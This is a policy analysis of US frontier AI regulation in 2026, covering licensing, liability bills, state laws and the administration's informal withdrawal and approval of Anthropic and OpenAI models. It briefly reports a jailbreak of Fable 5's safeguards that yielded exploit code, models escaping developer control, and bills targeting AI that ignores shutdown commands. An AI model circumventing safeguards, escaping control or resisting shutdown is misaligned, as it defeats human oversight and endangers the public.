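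A legislature can avoid the conflict if the licence regulates what a model does, regardless of the content of its answers. Courts do not require the four safeguards for such a *content-neutral* rule, and they have upheld restrictions on software that helps people make untraceable guns. A licence that required secure data centres and protection against escape would have a good chance of being upheld. Testing whether a model explains how to make a bioweapon does depend on the content of its answers, so a court might apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling reason and a rule no broader than necessary. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching even peaceful conflict resolution to terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. They expect this reasoning to work for bioweapons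 but warn that some judges may find loss of control, which worries the movement more, too abstract.

Duffield's description is therefore too broad. A licence to train seems fairly safe from legal challenge, since training is closer to running a factory than to publishing. A rule against publishing weights is more open to challenge, and a rule against publishing the research behind them would be much harder to defend.

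An American agency would also need clear authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency must have clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Mark and Scher are certain that licensing AI is such a question. They also doubt that a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to support its AI order. That law helps the government obtain scarce materials for defence, so using it to keep a product off the market would be strange.

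Even with a new statute, the agency might be too slow. Before a significant rule takes effect, the White House budget office can review the draft for 90 days, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can then review the final version for another 90 days. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer every comment. If the agency wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions, a separate law on paperwork can add more than 200 days. If the agency repeated this process each time it changed a threshold, it would usually be regulating the previous generation of models.

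Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from most of these steps. This has precedent, since a 2012 government survey found that agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But a court can still strike down a rule as *arbitrary and capricious* if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its evidence. Comments from outside experts help an agency avoid such mistakes, so an agency with few technical staff would take a risk by going without them. A reasonable compromise would let the agency tighten a threshold immediately and consult afterwards, with the change lapsing unless the agency confirmed it.

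Mark and Scher consider the constitutional right to due process less important, but they advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. This matters most when a licence is revoked, because a developer that has spent $1 billion on an approved training run has a much stronger claim to a hearing than one whose first application failed. ControlAI would let the regulator delete the finished system, with no provision for a hearing before or after.

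## What lawmakers have taken up and what they have dropped

As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither strict liability for catastrophic harm nor a licence requirement for frontier models. The states that regulate frontier developers mostly require them to publish safety plans and report accidents. Lawmakers have considered both liability and licensing since 2023. They narrowed the liability proposals at almost every stage of drafting. Licensing fell out of favour after 2023 but came up again in the autumn of 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face.

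### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, never contained strict liability, though people often remember it as a liability bill. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules, but the bill gave victims no new right to sue.

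The first version of the bill was stricter. It required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause such harm, and to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. It would also have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee them and let the attorney general seek penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked for most of these provisions to be removed, and in August 2024 Wiener largely agreed. The final text required only "reasonable care", the negligence standard, and replaced the division with a small board. It allowed civil penalties only if harm had occurred or was imminent, and capped a first penalty at 10% of the cost of the computation used in training.

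The amendments removed the parts closest to what pause campaigners want. The "reasonable assurance" standard had put the burden on the developer, and the division could have grown into a licensing office. The Future of Life Institute still supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the weaker text, while Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost and might miss smaller, equally dangerous ones. The ARCH Act avoids part of this objection because its threshold applies to the company rather than to individual models.

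Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to report their safety standards and catastrophic risks, according to *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the state gave up safety and liability provisions to get the bill passed, after lobbying by the technology industry. The law omits the previous bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. It also omits the independent audits required by an earlier draft of SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed.

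A developer could publish a safety plan, follow it, release a model that kills a thousand people, and owe nothing under SB 53, because the law penalises only failures to publish, report or comply. The victims' families would have to sue for negligence. The published plan might help them if the developer had ignored it, since the developer would then have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful, but a developer can reduce that risk by promising little in its plan.

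California brought audits back in 2026, when Newsom signed two further bills that LaCasse (2026) describes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. SB 813 has a state agency designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and stops unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. LaCasse notes that neither bill contains the "kill switch" from SB 1047. California still does not require developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model.

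### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature at first went further, passing the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill, by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, would have forbidden developers to release a model with an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Neither version gave victims a right to sue.

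Illinois has since added its own frontier AI law, SB 315. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan described the leading state laws as rules on transparency, auditing and retaliation against whistleblowers. Its summary of those laws did not include liability for the harm a model causes.

The California and New York bills never included strict liability. Their sponsors started with a state-enforced duty to avoid unreasonable risk, then gave up most of it. It is therefore unclear from these bills whether a legislature would reject the ARCH Act's rule. The industry would probably fight that rule hard, since it fought much weaker ones. The Rhode Island bills, which come closer to strict liability, have not passed.

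The main liability proposal in Congress in 2025 was a Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. According to Faegre Drinker, it would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and state and federal attorneys general sue developers and deployers in federal court. The bill is closer to the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill than to the ARCH Act, and most of the attention it received concerned chatbots and children.

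### Licensing in Congress since 2023

Senator Hawley, a Republican, had worked on a broader plan two years earlier with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Their one-page framework of September 2023 contained both of the pause movement's lesser demands. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The framework also called for a private right to sue over harms caused by AI. It asked Congress to make clear that AI companies are not protected by Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

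The framework never became a licensing statute. According to CSIS, the political mood turned against regulation, the federal government opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, and a narrower consensus formed around published safety frameworks. Blumenthal and Hawley narrowed their own plan too. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, though they would not have to pass the tests. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

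In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a transparency bill, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Developers that failed to comply would have faced civil penalties and court orders, according to Trahan's office, but the draft's penalties did not cover causing harm.

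#### The bargain over state law

The draft would also have overridden, or *preempted*, state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption, according to LawAI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to join him.

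The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, says the preemption clause targets state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override three state frontier AI laws. The clause might also have overridden the ARCH Act in any state that had adopted it, because the act applies only to frontier developers and expressly covers training. General negligence law would have been safer. A federal bill can therefore threaten strict liability without mentioning it. A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

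On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the step from discussion draft to bill took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. The July version, which the U.S. House of Representatives published as *The FRONTIER Act* with Obernolte named as the member introducing it, still overrode state frontier laws. Trahan's revised version, from the autumn, leaves stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor. The two changes are probably related, since Obernolte had long worked for preemption. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that he and Trahan are still talking.

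### The federal proposals of late 2026

Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI bills as of 4 December: FRONTIER, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with four other proposals.

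| Proposal | Approval before release | Liability rule | Power to block a model | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Pause until a new agency has a review process; superintelligence stays banned | None in the sponsors' summary, which relies on criminal penalties | Yes, through the pause and the ban | None stated in the summary | Announced September 2026 |
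| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | No | None reported | Yes | Stronger state laws survive | Revised bill, without its original Republican lead |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Yes | None reported | Yes | Stronger state laws survive | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government testing and binding standards | Developer liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Yes, including emergency orders | Stronger state laws survive | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 |
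| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | No general requirement reported | Duty of care | Yes, for certain models; the company can go to court | Overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no public text |
| Khanna's five-step plan | Certification of new models | Yes, with criminal penalties; no details | Not specified | Not specified | Posted on X, September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | No | None reported | Only by court order, for imminent catastrophic risks | Overrides state frontier laws | Leaked October 2026; revision promised |

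#### MONITOR and SAFE AI

MONITOR is the only one of the three serious bills with a full licence. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give a legal basis to something the Trump administration already does informally. Schiff's position seems to have hardened quickly. In September, he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). By 3 December, when his office issued a release carried by Targeted News Service, he was introducing a bill that required approval. But the bill relies on independent verification organisations to examine the models, and a lot would depend on who pays them and who can dismiss them.

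The SAFE AI Act does not require a general licence, but in some ways it is more demanding than one. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Act would cover internal use, which a release licence does not. Its testing might still have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because the attack began during a test, and the evaluators would have needed to question the test itself.

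Its liability rule is the most ambitious of the three. A developer would be liable for unintended actions its model takes against third parties. As under the Rhode Island bill, Hugging Face would have a better claim than the families of the 120 people killed by the pathogen. How far the rule goes beyond negligence depends on whether a developer can escape liability by showing that it took care.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight power would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. No other bill with a Republican sponsor goes nearly as far towards controlling the pace of development.

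Most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not start until the middle of 2028, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. The sponsors present the proposal as a work in progress, and Beyer asks for further comments in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. In the same release, Jacobs calls the proposal a floor and not a ceiling for state law. Maloy, the Republican, also wants to let Utah and other states set their own safeguards, so Republicans no longer all insist on preempting state law.

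#### The Senate's duty of care

In September, most hopes were for a different bill, which Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. Sources told Gold for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that nothing else could pass before 2027, and that they expected the bill as early as the following week. Nearly three months later, Hashim and colleagues did not include it among the three bills they considered serious.

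Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports the bill's terms as Senate aides described them to Reuters. Developers would have a *duty of care* requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

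A duty of care is a concept from negligence law, not strict liability. The draft might add a way to enforce that duty before anyone is hurt. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. It would depend on the text whether victims could use that proof, or the duty itself, in court. Cruz wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the bill covered only those threats, it would leave out loss of control, the pause movement's main concern.

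OpenAI was lobbying for a federal law at the same time. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company wanted "meaningful action over policy perfection". Progressives were asking for more. Representative Ro Khanna's plan from that week called for certification of new models, liability, criminal penalties and a new federal agency. Like the 2023 framework, it includes both of the movement's lesser demands and gives little detail.

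#### The ban and the pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to its summary, their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would punish people who violate the pause or the ban with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with a "corporate death penalty." The summary compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A new cabinet-level agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring commands to shut down, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

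The permanent ban defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people use the word for something well beyond human ability, so the sponsors probably want a higher threshold than the one in their summary. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* notes that OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If it does, the ban could apply to a product already on sale.

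None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which should help MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act, but President Trump could veto either.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft contains no licence for models. The government could block a model only if the risk met three tests, which Stanciuc (2026) lists in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*:

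- the risk is both foreseeable and imminent;
- it involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The numbers mirror those in California's SB 53, where they help define the risks a developer has to write about. In Anthropic's draft, they set what the government must prove before it can stop anything. A low figure is easy to accept as a reason to publish a plan, but even 50 people may be a high bar for intervening, because the government must show the danger before the event.

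The word "imminent" may exclude more cases than the figures do. Suppose evaluators found that a model gave real help with making a pathogen, but nobody knew of a group planning to use it. The risk of mass death would be foreseeable, but a judge might well decide it was not imminent. The Hugging Face attack would not have met the test by itself either, because it did too little damage. The government would have had to persuade a court that the same models were about to do something much worse.

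The procedure also favours the developer. To get an order, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question without deference to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm that could result without an order. This could matter a lot for a popular model, because lost revenue and disruption to customers are easier to prove than a disaster that has only been forecast.

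Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. The companies they evaluate could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors under such a system to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act includes standards for evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set any. The draft would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

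Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and argued that it would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. His reading is plausible because the draft also bars state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. A month later, California sued OpenAI under public nuisance law, seeking the kind of order that such a clause might prevent.

Anthropic's caution has some merit. A government that can stop a model can also use that power against a company it dislikes, and Hashim, a critic of the draft, says a capricious executive branch has targeted Anthropic. If courts treated models as speech, a law that set a defined test, required a judge's decision and put the burden on the government would be easier to defend than most licensing schemes. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment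 failures and automated research. But a court could review the government's decision quickly afterward, as in the Senate's proposal. Anthropic chose to make the government wait for the court, which is hard to reconcile with its own warnings about how fast the risks are growing.

Bot Mutiny reported in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) that an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints, but he did not promise to rewrite the three tests for blocking a model or the role of the court.

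### Endorsements and public opinion

The pause groups with professional staff have mostly backed bills that fall short of their own platforms. On 16 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute joined 19 other organisations in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as an individual. The signatories asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of state laws. They did not ask for a pause, a licence or strict liability, although the institute had published its liability bill two months earlier. They called their requests a minimum, and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies probably could not have agreed on much more.

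The SAFE AI Act does well by that minimum. The revised FRONTIER Act falls short because it has no binding federal safety standards, and Anthropic's draft fails on both standards and state law. The Senate draft, as the aides described it, would fail on state law.

ControlAI's support for Representative Ted Lieu's bill fits the same pattern. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It revives an element of SB 1047 that California has left out of every law since.

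Public opinion gives lawmakers some reason to act but little guidance on which rule to choose. A poll that Hashim and colleagues reported in December found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Someone could support a slowdown but dislike a licensing office, or prefer lawsuits against companies.

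## The informal approval of models in the United States in 2026

In June 2026, while Congress was still debating how to regulate frontier AI, the Trump administration forced one company to take its newest models offline and asked another to narrow a launch. No statute gives the government a general power to license AI models, and the White House denies that it is licensing them. Many commentators nevertheless call the result de facto licensing.

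### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made participation voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and can work with them to choose those partners. The public might therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days for the model.

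The order defines covered models solely by their ability to attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, published on the legal website Just Security on 8 June, Heath (2026) warned that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Four days later, the Commerce Department used an older law to do what the order had not authorised.

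### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, as News Times (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg News. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it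 turned both models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that result. The government may have had other evidence but has not published any.

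The US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 even though Anthropic had cooperated with it before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that American officials, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total looking for weaknesses in the safeguards. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic had said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

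Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Noqta's *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the withdrawal letter warned that controls could return if circumstances changed.

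Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. It also said it was still coordinating with officials on which other partners could have Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to give them access.

### The narrowed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but that day its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the "bad news" that the government had asked for a limited preview instead. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had shared the participants' names with the government. If other accounts are right, this understates the government's role. The Next Web (2026) reports that officials approved roughly 20 partners individually, and Park's *The Federal Gate* quotes a memo in which Altman told staff that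 the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch. The public launch followed on 9 July.

A White House official disputed this account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This may be legally correct for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI described only a request, but it is hard to believe as a description of what happened. A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI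 also received its request two weeks after the government had shown that it could restrict a competitor's model.

### The framework and what remains secret

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The White House said on 3 August that it had met the deadline, and the next day it reviewed the draft with several large technology companies. Those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement (Fortune, 2026). The administration had no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini (2026), and it was still unpublished on 13 October, when the policy analyst Adam Conner listed the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

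Only part of this secrecy comes from the order, which classifies the tests of cyber capability but not the framework. A White House official told Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that being unclassified did not mean the administration would broadcast it to everyone. The public does not know:

- the threshold above which a model is covered, or which models have crossed it;
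- what result in the government's tests would lead officials to ask for a delay;
- which organisations are trusted partners, and how they qualify;
- whether a developer in the scheme may share its model with foreign governments.

The last of these affects safety testing directly, because Britain's institute was among the testers of Fable 5. The secrecy also meant that a developer the White House had not briefed would have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms, as Semafor pointed out. Smaller laboratories complained about this to Fortune.

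### What a developer can do if officials object

If a developer gives the government its model for 30 days and officials then ask for another month, the order does not prevent the developer from releasing the model on day 31. But the Commerce Department could respond the same day with a letter like the one Anthropic received. This possibility gives the voluntary framework its force. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model.

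The developer would have little to appeal. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, and if no permission is required, officials have not formally refused anything. The framework gives officials up to 30 days with the model before partners receive it, but does not require anyone to reach a decision. The failed bill from the Center for AI Policy, by comparison, would have given applicants a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

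It is also unclear whom a developer would need to persuade. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic. Officials from other departments did not formally review the first letter. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

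A formal letter gives the developer more options, because the developer can apply for a licence or sue. Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the requirement a week later, so a judge probably had much less reason to decide whether it had been lawful.

### Whether using a model is an export

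Export-control law allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. It also covers *deemed exports*, in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company privately by sending it an "is informed" letter. Lutnick's letter relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

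This is a doubtful basis for withdrawing a chatbot. Users of Fable 5 send it questions and receive answers, but never see the model's weights or code. The department itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress is considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would hardly be necessary if it already could. The regulation on military intelligence also applies only to particular countries, whereas the letter also covered civilians from other countries, such as a Canadian lawyer.

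The department's best argument rests on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Access to a model could therefore let someone copy some of its abilities, and Anthropic has itself accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation with reconstructing a program's source code from the version a computer runs. Such reconstruction is possible but laborious, and the rules do not treat giving a foreign national that version as a deemed export. The comparison seems right as long as distillation is also difficult. If a rival could easily copy most of a model through its public interface, the department would have a much stronger case.

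The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, treating individual answers as controlled technology. An answer containing a working cyberweapon might qualify, but the letter targeted the models themselves and named no particular answers.

Americans lost access to the models under the letter only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreigners. A developer that verified its users' citizenship in advance could have kept serving Americans, at least until officials found another legal ground. Export control is therefore an unreliable substitute for a release licence, and it gives officials even less authority over training. Under the letter's reasoning, a company that trained a model using only American staff and did not share it would apparently not need a licence.

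### How much the restrictions delayed

| Model | Planned release | What happened | Access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Public, 9 June | Released on time, withdrawn 12 June, restored 1 July | No customers |
| Mythos 5 | Selected partners, 9 June | Released on time, withdrawn 12 June, partly restored from 26 June | No customers until 26 June, then approved American organisations |
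| GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) | Public, 26 June | Limited preview 26 June, public release 9 July | About 20 approved partners |

The public lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days and waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. Both periods were shorter than the 30 days in the order and much shorter than the 90 days in the earlier draft.

None of the letters or company statements describes a halt to training. The first letter may have slowed research at Anthropic, because the company's foreign employees could not legally use the new models. The 26 June exemption removed that obstacle for Mythos 5. The request to OpenAI concerned who could use a finished product.

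Later releases show no obvious slowdown either. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April and released Fable 5 about two months later. It had also released Claude Opus 5 by 9 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. OpenAI released Astra in September, less than three months after GPT-5.6. However, a few releases from two companies are weak evidence. If developers now wait several weeks for officials to test each finished model, every model could reach the public later even though releases remain just as frequent.

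### Arbitrary power, lost revenue and early warning

Dean Ball, who proposed with Ramakrishnan that regulators focus on companies instead of models, was among the first to call the arrangement licensing. In *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he argues that the nominally voluntary order created an involuntary preapproval system. His main complaint is that nobody knows what a developer must do to get a model cleared. Ball works at OpenAI, which had just had to narrow its launch, but he says the essay does not represent the company's views.

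His description of the arrangement as licensing captures the government's influence but makes the system sound more complete than it is. From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic was under a licence requirement, with penalties for breaking it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI received a request that it could not comfortably refuse. The framework is an offer that a small developer might safely ignore, particularly if its models are nowhere near the secret threshold.

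Ball also worries about investment. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he writes that a new model earns most of its money in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens that period. If the period lasts 90 days and revenue comes in evenly, a 13-day delay costs 14% of it and an 18-day delay costs 20%. These losses would be smaller if the government held back competing models for similar lengths of time, because the period would then start later but last almost as long. Ball's doubt that anyone would build a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved customers is harder to answer, because investors are spending on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to the whole world.

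OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step, but objected that a process like this keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. For example, users of Mythos 5 who were looking for vulnerabilities in order to fix them were without the model for two weeks because the government was concerned about hacking.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner worries more about abuse. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family has invested while delaying a rival's. He offers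 no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the list of trusted partners is secret, so outsiders would have trouble finding out.

Few of these critics object to early government involvement in itself. Conner thinks the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that reviewing models before release could give earlier warning of vulnerabilities and routes to misuse. It also warns that a voluntary review may miss dangers if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if officials have too little time.

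The strongest practical argument for informal power is speed. An American agency can take eight months to issue an ordinary rule, whereas Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5's release. If the model had given thousands of people a new way to attack hospitals, even three days would have seemed slow. But officials acting this quickly are more likely to make mistakes, and according to Anthropic, they withdrew a product over something that older models could do. The need for speed and the risk of mistakes are together a good reason to allow emergency orders that expire quickly unless the government can justify them, but they do not explain why the standard for ordinary releases should be secret.

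Ball would replace approval of individual models with oversight of companies. As SmarterX summarises the proposal, the government would certify independent auditors to check whether each company followed its own published safety framework. Companies would know the rules in advance, and politicians would have fewer opportunities to favour one model over another. The main weakness, which California's SB 53 shares, is that a company could easily comply by promising little.

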